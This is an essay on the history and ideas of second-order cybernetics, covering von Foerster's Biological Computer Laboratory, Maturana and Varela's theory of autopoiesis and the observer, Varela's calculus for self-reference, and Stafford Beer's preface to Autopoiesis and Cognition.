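# Francisco Varela, Heinz von Foerster and the Observer in Second-Order Cybernetics

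## Varela, von Foerster and the Biological Computer Laboratory

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, and the Macy Conferences, held from 1946 to 1953, brought engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists together to discuss it. Second-order cybernetics grew out of this work in the early 1970s. It also deals with feedback and self-reference, but it includes the observer, whoever describes a system, in what it studies. Its main architect was Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), a Viennese physicist and inventor who ran the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois. Francisco Varela (1946–2001), a Chilean biologist, became his friend and one of the field's leading theorists.

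### From the thermostat to the observer

A thermostat is the usual example of feedback. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, and a comparator compares the reading with a chosen value. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on a heater, which changes the temperature the sensor measures next. The system's output becomes its input, and this loop keeps the difference between the actual and chosen temperatures small.

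Wiener had encountered feedback loops in work on anti-aircraft aiming, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had encountered them in a tremor that appears when a patient reaches for something. According to Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, scientists had long rejected purpose as metaphysics but now readmitted it as behaviour that a loop steers towards a goal, and most of the Macy participants assumed that the nervous system worked in the same way. In this first-order cybernetics, the mind is a self-regulating mechanism that the scientist observes from outside.

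Someone has to choose the temperature for a heating system and decide that the heater belongs to the system and the window does not. In 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that cyberneticians apply their principles to themselves. Von Foerster turned this suggestion into a programme in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, a course and a book that he and his students produced in 1973–74. Müller writes in *A Brief History of the BCL* (2000) that a cybernetics of "observing systems" was to expand and supplement the existing cybernetics of "observed systems". A description of *Observing Systems* (1984), a collection of von Foerster's papers, distinguishes the systems "we study" from the systems "we are". A person who explains how a frog or a machine knows something also knows things by similar mechanisms, so the explanation has to cover that person too.

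### Autopoiesis and closure

Varela and his teacher, the neurobiologist Humberto Maturana, came to the subject from biology. They wanted to define living things in terms of physical mechanism alone, and called them machines in an unusual sense. As Poyser explains in *Emoción y finalidad en los sistemas vivos*, a living system keeps its own organization constant, whereas a thermostat keeps a temperature constant.

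The *organization* of a system is the set of relations that makes it the kind of thing it is. Its *structure* is the actual parts and relations that realize that organization. A mechanical thermostat and an electronic one have the same organization but different structures. An animal's structure changes throughout its life while its organization persists.

An *autopoietic* system (from the Greek for self-producing) is a network of processes that produces the components which regenerate the network and form its boundary. The standard example is the living cell, whose chemistry makes the membrane that holds it together. An *allopoietic* system produces something other than itself. A car factory, for example, makes cars but depends on outside builders and suppliers for its own walls and machines.

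*Organizational closure* is the property of a network whose processes depend on one another recursively and so form a unit. An organizationally closed system can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in the nutrients it needs to live. In Poyser's account, when Maturana and Varela wrote that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs, they were describing what determines a system's response, not denying this exchange. An outside event can disturb the system, but the system itself determines the changes that follow, and these remain subordinate to maintaining its organization.

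Closure is easily confused with feedback. A thermostat has a feedback loop, but the loop doesn't produce the sensor or the heater. Rubin and colleagues complain that writers also confuse closure with recursive algorithms, self-organization and biochemical cycles. Closure is also broader than autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela counted the nervous system as a closed network too, because its activity leads to more of its own activity, and they denied that it is a device for processing information from outside.

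### The laboratory in Urbana

Von Foerster did physics research under the Nazi regime but never received his doctorate, because he could not supply the required "Proof of Aryan Descent". After the war he earned his living in Vienna half as a communications technician and half as a radio journalist. In 1948 he published a small book on memory, which reached Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who chaired the Macy Conferences. McCulloch invited him to speak there in 1949 and backed him for a post at Illinois. The conference group made von Foerster, its newest member, the editor of its proceedings.

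Von Foerster planned the BCL in 1957 and opened it on 1 January 1958 as a division of the Department of Electrical Engineering. According to Gaian Systems, a website on cybernetics and Gaia theory, when a reporter asked about the name, he answered that he proposed to build a nonlinear computer whose response would depend on its own state. One of the laboratory's machines, the Numarete, could tell how many objects were in front of it. Its photocells and simple electronic neurons all worked in parallel, while an ordinary computer of the time took one step after another.

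W. Ross Ashby, the English psychiatrist who wrote one of the standard textbooks of cybernetics, held a professorship at the laboratory from 1961 to 1972. Maturana came later, after von Foerster had met him at a conference in Europe, visited his laboratory in Santiago in the 1960s and invited him to Illinois. The BCL issued Maturana's *Biology of Cognition* (1970) as Research Report 9.0. Müller sees von Foerster's and Maturana's work of these years as parallel and mutually stimulating, and warns against treating either as derived from the other.

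Most of the laboratory's money came from the military. Of the 25 grants and contracts in Müller's list of sponsors, 17 came from the Air Force, the Navy or the Army, which then had very large budgets for basic research. The grants and contracts had titles such as "Theory and Circuitry of Systems with Mind-Like Behavior". According to Müller, the laboratory never delivered anything the military used.

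The BCL called much of this work "bionics", which meant analysing biological processes, formalizing them and implementing them on computers. Müller describes it as an alternative to "artificial intelligence", a label that dates from 1956 and proved far more successful. Symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, came to dominate under that label. Froese (2010), in *From Cybernetics to Second-Order Cybernetics*, argues that cybernetics split into two traditions. One ran from symbolic AI to modern cognitive science, and the other ran through second-order cybernetics to the enactive approach, which treats cognition as the activity of a living body and which Varela later helped to found.

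The two sides had more in common than this family tree suggests. Both drew on the model neurons that McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised in 1943, and around 1970 the BCL was designing databases that citizens could question in ordinary language, a project that might have suited any AI laboratory. But they disagreed over what cognition is, and there was also personal friction. As early as 1959, Maturana was on difficult terms with the laboratory of Marvin Minsky, a leader of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1972 an anonymous referee called a BCL proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Müller infers from the projects the referee knew about that the referee was close to MIT.

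By then the laboratory was already failing. The Mansfield Amendment, which took effect around 1970, restricted military research money to projects with direct military applications. Its sponsors meant to rein in the armed forces during the Vietnam War, but the BCL did no weapons work and so lost its income. *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, a later study by Müller based on letters, puts more weight on a reorganization at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which removed the two officials who had looked after this kind of work. The two explanations are compatible, since the law made such projects hard to defend and the officials who would have defended them were gone.

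In February 1972 von Foerster unsuccessfully asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 for a "citizen-society problem solving interface". That August he wrote to his former colleague, the philosopher Gotthard Günther, that he had one employee left and was paying her and all other expenses himself. The laboratory's last grant came from the POINT Foundation of Stewart Brand, who published the countercultural *Whole Earth Catalog*. It paid for *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, the book that announced the turn to the observer and the laboratory's final project. Von Foerster decided to retire in 1974, and by 1976 the university had closed what remained of the laboratory.

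### Varela's road to Urbana

Varela took his degree in biology at the University of Chile in 1967. In the obituary *Francisco J. Varela (1946-2001)*, his later collaborator Evan Thompson (2001) repeats a story Varela liked to tell. As an undergraduate, Varela burst into Maturana's office and announced that he wanted to study "the role of mind in the universe". Maturana told him he had come to the right place.

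He then went to Harvard, as Maturana had, and did his doctorate there between 1968 and 1970 under Torsten Wiesel, later a Nobel laureate. His thesis was about insect eyes. Its subtitle, "information processing in the compound eye", contained vocabulary he would soon reject. During these years he befriended von Foerster and, through him, got to know cybernetics. He turned down a research post at Harvard and an assistant professorship elsewhere to help build up science in Chile, and landed there on 2 September 1970, two days before Salvador Allende won the presidency. Over the next three years he and Maturana, now colleagues, worked out the theory of autopoiesis.

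Letelier (2022) reports in *Cybernetics in Chile* that von Foerster and Maturana taught cybernetics to the engineers and administrators of Synco, the Allende government's attempt to run the economy with cybernetic methods. In June and July 1973 the two gave a postgraduate course in Santiago called "Cognitive Processes". On 11 September the army overthrew the government. Varela, a strong supporter of Allende, fled with his family to Costa Rica and then to the United States, where he taught at the University of Colorado's medical school in Denver until 1978.

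Letters from that autumn show von Foerster looking for a job for Maturana. Universities told him that Maturana had done nothing but philosophize for years and that they had no use for philosophers. Von Foerster eventually put together two half-time posts, but Maturana decided to stay in Chile. Letelier credits von Foerster with doing all he could to protect many others caught up in the coup. The clearest recorded help von Foerster gave Varela was with a publication.

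### Getting autopoiesis into print

Maturana and Varela had finished a long English manuscript, *Autopoiesis: The Organization of Living Systems*, by the end of 1971. The established international publishers turned it down. The University of Chile had it translated into Spanish and published it as *De máquinas y seres vivos* in 1973, with a preface by the British management cybernetician Stafford Beer. Varela told this story in a preface he wrote for the book twenty years later. He reused that text, barely altered, as the memoir "The early days of autopoiesis: Heinz and Chile" (1996), this time to acknowledge what he owed to von Foerster.

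While working on the book, the two biologists also wrote a short paper with their colleague Ricardo Uribe, based on a computer simulation of a minimal autopoietic system. An inventory of the University of Illinois Archives' *Ricardo B. Uribe Papers, 1948-1997* lists a "second writing" of the paper from 1972, under a different title, so the text was in circulation about two years before it was published. According to Poyser's summary of Varela's preface, von Foerster helped refine it. Bruce Clarke, a literary scholar who has written widely on systems theory, adds in Gaian Systems' *Francisco Varela in the Systems Counterculture* that von Foerster also acted as go-between with the editors of the journal *BioSystems*, where the paper appeared. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) was ten pages long, with Varela as lead author, and gave an international scientific readership its first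 account of the theory.

The English book took six more years. The BCL issued the manuscript as a technical report in September 1975, and Clarke says its text is identical to the one that the Dordrecht publisher Reidel printed in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). This can be true of only part of the 1980 book, which also reprints *Biology of Cognition*. That essay had also first appeared as a BCL report, so von Foerster's laboratory had issued both of the book's main texts before a commercial publisher did.

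Writers disagree about Varela's position at the laboratory. Rubin and colleagues call him a visiting researcher, while Clarke says that he visited von Foerster "with some frequency" but "never worked or studied there". The records support Clarke on whether Varela held a post. Thompson traces Varela's career from Harvard to Santiago to Denver and mentions no appointment at Illinois, and Müller lists him among the students and co-workers of Maturana who "developed ties" to the laboratory. The BCL gave publication numbers to the 1974 paper and to Varela's 1975 calculus for self-reference, but Müller says its list also included work by guests. "Visiting researcher" is therefore fair if it means a visitor who did research and published through the laboratory, but no known document shows that he held a position there.

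Varela and von Foerster remained friends after the laboratory closed and after second-order cybernetics stopped being Varela's full-time interest. The British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville (2002), in *Francisco Varela (1946–2001)*, remembers Varela in 1977 as the "bright young star" of the field. By the summer of 1979, when he and Varela finished a paper together, Glanville thought Varela was already moving away, towards Buddhism and French intellectual life. Yet in 1981 Varela wrote the introduction to von Foerster's *Observing Systems*, which Clarke and Hansen quote in *Emergence and Embodiment*. He complained that models of cognition and artificial intelligence were still "severely dominated" by the idea that information enters from an outer world, is processed and leaves as output. He also thought hardly anyone questioned the belief that an objective description doesn't depend on who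 gives it. Von Foerster's late work had challenged both assumptions, and Varela thought the closure of cognizing systems, "living or otherwise", was the idea that could turn this challenge into a scientific programme.

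## How an observer enters every description

The models that Varela criticized in 1981 left out the person who describes the system. In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana had begun to include that person, and von Foerster and Varela later expressed the idea mathematically.

### Drawing a distinction

A description starts when someone separates a thing from its background, an act called a *distinction*. When a biologist at a microscope picks out a cell from the fluid around it, she divides her field of view into a unit and its surroundings. Because she sees both, she can relate them. For example, she can note that sugar is running low outside the cell and that the cell has started to move.

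In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana treats this double view as the observer's special position. To describe something, he writes, is to list its actual or possible interactions and relations. This requires at least one other thing to relate it to, and the observer is always the final point of reference. The cell has no double view. In Maturana's terms, an organism's *niche* is the part of the world it can interact with, and its "environment" is what the observer sees around it. The two only partly overlap. A bee responds to a petal's ultraviolet markings, which a person can't see without instruments, while the person sees a red that the bee barely detects.

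Maturana came to this view through experiments on colour. In his work on frogs around 1960, he had described cells in the retina as detectors of prey and enemies and assumed that the frog perceives a world that exists independently of it. This assumption became a problem when he and his colleagues began studying colour vision in 1964. Many different mixtures of light produce the same colour experience, so they could not explain colours by mapping the light onto the activity of the retina. They tried correlating retinal activity with the colours people report instead, and in 1968 they published a way to generate the observer's whole range of colours from that activity.

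Maturana concluded that light only triggers activity that the nervous system itself determines. He added that nothing in the nervous system's operation distinguishes a perception from a hallucination, so only someone who can also see the surroundings can tell them apart. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because colour would also not match wavelength if the eye compared light from different parts of a scene, and the eye would still be responding to the scene.

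### The pilot who never left the cockpit

Maturana's best-known illustration is a pilot who lands in total darkness. The pilot can't see out and only keeps the instrument readings within certain limits. When he climbs down, his friends congratulate him on a perfect flight and landing. He is bewildered, because as far as he knows he only controlled some dials.

The friends' account depends on their having seen the aircraft and the airfield together. They can call a gust an input and the pilot's correction an output because they watched the gust arrive from outside. They can say that his purpose was to reach the runway because they can relate the aircraft to the runway, and that the altimeter gave him information about his height because they can compare the dial with the ground. In the cockpit there was only a reading that drifted and a movement that brought it back. Maturana holds that a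 living system works like the cockpit, and that input, purpose and information belong to the friends' description.

Whether the readings count as inputs depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. If an engineer draws it around the pilot and leaves the dials outside, the readings are inputs. If the boundary encloses the pilot, dials and controls, the same readings are internal states. The friends' account is still needed to explain why the pilot survived, because his survival depended on the altimeter correctly showing his height above the ground.

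In *Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things*, von Foerster (2003) measured information in a way that depends on the observer. When one organism watches another make a signal, the information it gains is the set of relations it can work out between the signal and its own picture of the environment. The amount, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of relations. The same signal therefore gives three bits to an observer who can work out eight relations and one bit to an observer who can work out only two. Von Foerster concluded that "the environment contains no information."

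Maturana summed up the position as "Anything said is said by an observer." This makes the speaker part of biology, since the observer is a living system and whatever holds for living systems holds for the observer too. Von Foerster added the corollary that anything said is said *to* an observer, which brings in a second person, and with that person a shared language and a society.

### Stable results of a loop

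If people never step outside their own perception, it is puzzling that they see steady objects such as tables and chairs. Von Foerster offered an answer in Geneva in June 1976, in a talk for the eightieth birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget. A creature's movements and sensations change each other in a loop, and each state of the loop results from applying some operation to an earlier state. If the loop runs long enough, it may settle on a result x that the operation F no longer changes, so that x = F(x). Von Foerster called such a result an *eigenvalue*, or an *eigenbehaviour* if it is a pattern of behaviour (*eigen* is German for "own").

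Von Foerster's simplest example is the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting from 4, it gives 3, then 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, approaching 2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, also approaching 2. Applying the operation to 2 gives 2, and each step from any other number halves the distance to 2, so the results approach 2 wherever they start. He proposed that an object is a "token" for a stability of this kind. On this view, a ball is what remains constant while a child grasps it, turns it and looks at it again.

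One of von Foerster's examples, e raised to the cosine of x, settles into a pair of values, about 2.445 and 0.464, each of which produces the other. He used it as a model of two people whose behaviours stabilize each other. Another example is "This sentence has … letters", which is true when completed with either "thirty-one" or "thirty-three". No number makes "This sentence is composed of … letters" true.

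Von Foerster went too far when he said that eigenvalues are always discrete and that small disturbances always lead back to one of them. The operation "leave it as it is" has every number as an eigenvalue, and repeated doubling drives every number except zero towards infinity. Whether a loop settles depends on the operation, and nobody had written down the operation for a child with a ball. He admitted that he was making his case "suggestively" and that a rigorous version would take more time and space.

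The mathematician Louis Kauffman writes in *On the Cybernetics of Fixed Points* that a world created by the observer looks at first like solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists, and then like a tautology, since nobody else could have the observer's impressions. He adds in *Eigenform* that the idea doesn't deny an underlying reality from which the objects come. This fits the arithmetic example, where the value 2 depends on the rule, because in perception the world may supply part of the rule.

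### A third value

A science that includes its own observer has to allow descriptions that refer to themselves, which logicians had reason to avoid. The sentence "This sentence is false", for example, is false if it is true and true if it is false. In a lecture on ethics published in 1991 and reprinted in *Understanding Understanding*, von Foerster (2003) says that fear of such paradoxes was the justification for keeping observers out of their own descriptions. Varela tried to remove that justification with his calculus.

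He started from *Laws of Form* (1969), in which the English mathematician George Spencer-Brown derived logic from the act of drawing a distinction. The calculus has a single symbol, the mark, which stands for the marked side of a distinction and also for the act of crossing its boundary. If a pair of brackets represents the mark and a blank represents the unmarked side, there are two laws:

- Calling:( ) =. Naming the marked side twice is the same as naming it once.
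- Crossing: (( )) = blank. Crossing the boundary and crossing back leads to where one began.

This becomes ordinary propositional logic if we read "marked" as true, "unmarked" as false, brackets around an expression as "not", and two expressions side by side as "or".

The form f = (f) equals its own negation. If f is marked, then (f) is a mark inside a mark, which the law of crossing reduces to a blank, so f is unmarked. If f is unmarked, then (f) is a mark, so f is marked. Since neither value is consistent, negation has no eigenvalue, in von Foerster's terms. Adding such a form to ordinary logic also produces a contradiction. The law of excluded middle makes "f or not f" true. Because not f is f, this reduces to f, so f is true. Then not f is false, and since f and not f are the same, the calculus can no longer distinguish true from false.

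Varela's "A Calculus for Self-Reference" appeared in 1975 with introductory comments by von Foerster and R. H. Howe. It adds a third value, "autonomous", which is its own negation. "The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic" (Varela, 1979), a companion paper submitted in June 1975, gives the truth tables. Under "or", true combined with any value gives true, false leaves the other value unchanged, and autonomous with autonomous gives autonomous.

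| p | not p | p or true | p or false | p or autonomous | p or not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | autonomous | true |
| autonomous | autonomous | true | autonomous | autonomous | autonomous |

The last column shows that excluded middle fails. "p or not p" is never false, but when p is autonomous it isn't true either. "p implies p" fails in the same way. Admitting f = (f) requires giving up excluded middle, because the argument that true equals false depended on it.

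Varela states four theorems about the system. Once the variables have values, every expression has a value, and only one, so the calculus is consistent. The axioms yield every equation that the tables make valid. Adding any equation that the axioms don't yield makes the calculus inconsistent. Excluded middle is such an equation. Setting p to autonomous would make autonomous equal to true, and negating both sides would then make it equal to false.

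So the calculus proves that a self-negating form can have a place in a consistent and complete logic. That answers the general fear of paradox von Foerster described, but it doesn't prove anything about cells or observers. As Varela notes, his tables are identical to those the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, in which the third value means "undefined". The tables don't distinguish a self-governing thing from a sentence whose truth is unsettled, and a computer can work through them without producing any part of itself. Varela's name for the third value, "autonomous", comes from his biology.

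Varela also acknowledged a difficulty in the logic. He defined a way to write "the value of p is v", but under this definition the statement "p is autonomous" is itself autonomous when p is, even if it is a separate statement that doesn't refer to itself. He called this "highly unpalatable" and thought truth tables were too weak a tool for studying self-reference. In *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, Kauffman points to another limit. Varela's calculus takes the autonomous state as an axiom, but Kauffman argues that it can be constructed from a domain whose elements can act on one another and on themselves.

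Varela (1984) later extended the comparison in *The Creative Circle*, which sets the living cell beside M. C. Escher's picture of two hands drawing each other and Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which relies on a mathematical sentence that in effect states its own unprovability. Varela writes that in each case, levels that ought to stay apart close into a loop and a new unit appears. The likeness is real but loose. Gödel's sentence doesn't need a third value, because if the formal system is consistent, the sentence is true and the system can't prove it. Unlike a sentence, a cell's loop makes things, through chemical reactions that take time and use energy. Rubin and colleagues treat the logical paradoxes as forerunners of organizational closure and say that the step from logic to biology "is not deductive".

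### Two kinds of explanation

Maturana had concluded from the pilot that anyone who uses purposes or inputs to explain an organism is mixing the observer into the explanation. Varela later relaxed this view in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), where he argues that two kinds of explanation complement each other. In the foreword to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana refers readers to that book for Varela's own views.

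An *operational* explanation traces causes from part to part, while a *symbolic* explanation treats one thing as standing for another. Genetics uses both. A biochemist can trace how a ribosome reads a strand of RNA and how each carrier molecule delivers its amino acid. A geneticist says that the triplet GGU codes for glycine, which can leave out the intermediate steps because they run the same way every time. Varela accepted such statements as long as nobody mistook the code for an additional cause acting among the molecules. He also required that the regularity arise within the closed system itself and that the symbols combine with one another, as triplets do in a gene.

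This corrects the weakness in the pilot example. The friends' story about the runway is a legitimate explanation of the flight at another level, and they are wrong only if they think the runway was part of what happened inside the cockpit. The same idea also let Varela bring back purpose, which he and Maturana had ruled out of biology in 1973.

### Can an observer describe something independent of observers?

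Allowing both kinds of explanation leaves the harder problem of whether a living system's identity depends on an observer. In the 1973 text, Maturana and Varela wrote that a living system actively maintains an identity that is independent of its interactions with an observer. In 1970, Maturana had written that a changing unit keeps its identity "only with respect to the observer". Both statements appear in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, whose editors, Robert Cohen and Marx Wartofsky, noted a related tension in their preface. They wrote that describing such a system from outside "already seems to violate" the requirement that it refer only to itself.

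If "independent" means that someone has described the cell without any observer's concepts, the claim contradicts the dictum, and no description could support it. But it can also mean that the cell doesn't need anyone to watch it to hold together. Observers can test this causal claim. They can leave a culture alone overnight and find the cells intact in the morning, or stop the reactions that rebuild the membrane and find the contents dispersing. In *The Creative Circle*, Varela describes the cell in this second way, as making its own boundary and so creating the conditions under which someone can pick it out. The stars in a constellation, by contrast, form a unit only because people on Earth group them. Observers draw both distinctions, but in the case of the cell they are following a boundary that the cell produces.

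This reading preserves the 1973 claim but weakens the more radical statements. On this reading, observers can find out how a thing behaves when nobody is observing it, which is most of what a scientific realist wants.

Critics also make the broader charge that the position refutes itself. If everything said is said by an observer, then so is this claim, and it is unclear why it should apply to anyone else. Maturana accepts the circularity. He writes that he speaks as an observer and that the validity of each statement depends on that of the whole theory, which in turn explains how he can make it. This avoids contradiction but doesn't show that the theory is true, and a rival theory could explain equally well how its own author can make its claims.

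It also looks odd to use recordings from retinas to argue that nobody has knowledge of an independent world. Maturana replies that to know is "to be able to operate adequately", so the recordings count as knowledge because scientists can act successfully on them. He grants that interactions must take place in some substratum, but denies that anyone can describe it apart from an observer. A realist will answer that people already learn something about the substratum when some actions succeed and others fail.

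Von Foerster attacked the ideal of objectivity by arguing that removing the observer's properties, including the ability to observe and describe, leaves no description. He was right that every description needs a describer, but it doesn't follow that the content of every description depends on who gives it. Two people who read a thermometer correctly get the same number. His better argument, which started second-order cybernetics, is that a complete theory of the brain has to account for its own author. He also thought that whether a person stands apart from the universe or is part of it is undecidable in principle, so each person has to choose an answer and take responsibility for it.

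Varela's answer to the charge of relativism was more careful. He wrote in 1984 that reality is neither constructed at whim nor simply given, because the first would assume a starting point inside the mind and the second a starting point outside it. People find themselves with regularities that come from their shared biological and social history, and they can learn from experience only that their way of living is viable. Viability does rule some things out, since a pilot with a faulty altimeter may crash. But Varela went on to say that nobody in particular can claim a better understanding "in a universal sense". This doesn't follow, because a pilot whose altimeter works understands the situation better than one whose altimeter doesn't, whatever history they share.

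### From epistemology to phenomenology

In a footnote to the same essay, Varela named phenomenology as an important exception to the usual split between subject and object. Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded in the early twentieth century, is the philosophical study of experience as people live it. It became central to Varela's later work, and Tom Froese argues in a 2011 article that this change was a natural development of second-order cybernetics. Varela first looked for a theory of knowledge that could accommodate the self-reference of life and mind, and then for a foundation in experience itself, which required disciplined ways of examining it. The observer, previously a position in an argument, became a person whose experience researchers could study.

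The change had a precedent in Maturana's colour experiments, which worked only once he treated people's reports of colour as data. In the 1990s Varela developed this into a method he called neurophenomenology. Researchers train people to describe their experience closely, then use the descriptions to interpret recordings of their brains and the recordings to help refine the descriptions. The dictum applies here too, because someone who reports an experience is already describing it, and the researcher who matches the report to a recording is a second observer, who may draw different distinctions.

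## Stafford Beer's preface to Autopoiesis and Cognition

Varela applied the theory of the observer to the study of experience, and Stafford Beer, the British management cybernetician who wrote the preface to *Autopoiesis*, applied it to firms, hospitals and governments. Beer based his *viable system model*, a plan for running organizations, on the human nervous system. The historian Eden Medina, whom Poyser quotes, describes the model as leaving the parts of an organization as free as possible to arrange their own work, while keeping vertical channels of control to hold the whole steady. Fernando Flores, an official in Allende's government, hired Beer to apply such ideas to the Chilean economy in Synco (also called Cybersyn), which the 1973 coup cut short. Sáez Rubilar, in *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, quotes Varela's recollection that Beer was very enthusiastic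 about the manuscript on autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela asked him for a preface, and he agreed at once.

### Wholes and their identity

Beer's *Preface* (1980) opens with a complaint about universities. Science began by sorting things into categories, Beer argues, and scholars still make their careers by knowing more than anyone else about one small category. They publish more and more papers while understanding of the world recedes, because the world is a system whose parts interact, and sorting the parts destroys the relations between them. Beer thinks interdisciplinary projects don't help, and he pictures the specialists holding hands in a ring while their topic slips down the hole in the middle. He had thought no university could house work that belongs to no discipline, and he congratulates the University of Chile on proving him wrong.

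Maturana and Varela are less hostile to analysis than this suggests. According to their introduction in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, an explanation shows how a thing's components generate it through their interactions and relations. Analysis loses these relations only if it stops at a list of parts. Biochemists, for example, found the circular chemistry of the cell by working out which enzyme makes which molecule.

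Beer thinks the theory also solves the old problem of what makes something the same thing after it has changed. He starts from Maturana and Varela's description of an autopoietic system as a *homeostat*, a device that holds some critical variable within limits. In this case the variable is the system's own organization. Every measurable property may change, and the system survives as long as its organization does. A caterpillar that becomes a moth is one animal throughout, and there is no need to suppose that some hidden substance stays the same. "The very continuation is 'it'," Beer writes. He jokes that Bishop Berkeley, who held that to exist is to be perceived, got the argument backwards. In Beer's view, a thing doesn't vanish when nobody observes it, but it may be unrecognizable when someone next looks.

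This solves less than Beer claims. Organization determines only what kind of thing a system is, so it can't make one bacterium in a dish a different individual from another. To explain that difference, Beer has to rely on the unbroken history of each particular network, and that history has two continuations when a bacterium divides.

The word "homeostat" can also mislead. Ashby, the psychiatrist who worked at the BCL, had built a machine of that name, and in 2010 Tom Froese and John Stewart interpreted autopoiesis in terms of his framework. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, object that the two theories describe different things. Ashby's machine has fixed parts. It was nicknamed *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine, because it stays at rest until something disturbs it, then changes state until its critical variables are back within limits.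 A cell's molecules break down even when nothing disturbs it, and the cell lasts only because the network keeps making new ones, so its pattern of production stays constant while its molecules are replaced.

Bich and Arnellos therefore call "homeostatic" an unfortunate term. Maturana and Varela seem to have noticed the problem, since they added "or rather a relations-static" to their definition. Beer kept the cybernetic sense, and he returns to the idea of a system that cancels disturbances when he writes about political reform.

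### Purpose and its return

Beer was just as pleased that the theory did away with purpose. He had long believed that observers bring in purpose to explain a system that settles into one of several stable states, as a ball on uneven ground rolls into one hollow or another without aiming for it. Maturana and Varela granted only that naming a machine's purpose helps people picture it and shortens the explanation. Beer expected their argument against purpose to matter as much to the philosophy of science as David Hume's attack on causality. Yet he wrote that a human being keeps his identity, "which alone is his 'purpose'".

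Varela eventually came close to that last remark, without the inverted commas. In 1979 he accepted purpose as a legitimate way to describe organisms. But Thompson (2004) recounts in *Life and mind* that Varela still denied, in his papers up to the early 1990s, that autopoiesis itself involves any purpose. In June 1999 Thompson told him by email that this seemed inconsistent with his commitment to phenomenology. Varela was "still quite suspicious" of purpose and preferred to speak of *sense-making*, the way an organism's activity gives things around it a value. Sucrose, for example, is food only in relation to a bacterium that can metabolize it. By December he thought that "a full fledged teleology", or theory of purposes, did come back, as something "intrinsic to life in action".

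Varela and Andreas Weber defended this view in a paper published in 2002, after Varela's death. They argue that people know purpose first from their own wish to go on existing, and can then recognize it in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whose work they drew, had given a further reason, which Poyser quotes. An organism has to keep running to exist, while a feedback device still exists when it is idle.

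Thompson argues that the early and late positions are compatible. On his reading, the 1973 book rejected only the narrower notion of teleonomy, the neo-Darwinian practice of explaining living things by their functions. The later paper defends Immanuel Kant's idea of an organism as a "natural purpose", a whole that organizes itself. The definition of autopoiesis still doesn't mention purposes, which arise only when an actual organism deals with its surroundings.

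The 1973 text partly supports him, because it singles out the biologist Jacques Monod for postulating a teleonomic organization. But it also places purpose, aim and function in the observer's domain, with no exception for Kant's kind of purpose, along with the relations between an organism and its surroundings. Thompson's reconciliation therefore needs the extra premise that those relations matter to the organism itself. A bacterium needs sugar to survive whether or not anyone is watching, so it has something to lose. It is harder to infer from the human wish to live that the bacterium strives for anything.

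### A car, a radiator and a code

Beer illustrates the point about inputs and outputs with a car. As a system for getting from A to B, it takes in water for the radiator, and its output is movement. Now suppose two men push a car up to another car and connect the two batteries with leads. Once the engine fires, they remove the leads and run it hard in neutral. This time movement is an input, and one of the outputs is hotter water in the radiator. Anyone who knows about cars can guess that the battery was flat, but a scientist who had never seen a car might conclude that it is a water heater that works only after somebody pushes it.

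Beer concludes that measurements mean little without a theory of the thing measured, and he thinks autopoiesis supplies one. A cow makes and maintains itself, but an observer who widens the boundary to the whole dairy farm can treat the cow as allopoietic, a component with grass as its input and milk as its output. The observer's choice is still limited. In the car example, fuel burns and the engine heats the water under either description, so the observer can only choose which of the existing flows to call inputs and outputs.

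Beer found it much harder to accept what Maturana and Varela wrote about information. They held that coding is the observer's notion, that messages and information have no place in an account of self-reproduction, and that language is "intrinsically non-informative". His first reactions included "plainly wrong" and "outrageous". He explains that most cyberneticians thought information fully explained how a system survives. On their view, parents pass on a DNA code before their own tissues age and die, so the individual is insignificant compared with the code. After a "profound inward struggle", Beer decided that the biologists were right and that "we observers invent the codes".

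Beer reports this conversion in the preface but doesn't argue for it. He admits he doesn't know whether the claims about information led him to understand autopoiesis or the other way round. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* itself argues that a living unit has to exist before it can reproduce, and that when one organism affects another, the second organism's organization determines the response. Neither point shows that a cell could do without the regularity that geneticists call a code, and Varela's later account of symbolic explanation allowed geneticists to keep using the word "code".

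Beer also drew a political lesson. He thought that if life isn't a matter of transmitting codes, nobody can appeal to biology to justify treating individuals as expendable for the sake of the species. But the lesson doesn't depend on the biology, because even if organisms did exist to carry codes, that wouldn't give anyone a right to sacrifice them.

### Institutions as living things

Maturana and Varela left open whether human societies are living systems, but Beer had no doubt that they are. He wrote that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic because it survives, its way of surviving meets Maturana and Varela's criteria, and it may change its whole appearance and apparent purpose in the process. His examples range from firms, schools and hospitals to government departments and whole countries. Since Maturana and Varela had made autopoiesis sufficient for life, he added, such an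 institution must be alive. He granted that this "certainly sounds odd", but the word "alive" mattered less to him than the point that an institution has an identity in the biological sense and isn't just a collection of interested parties.

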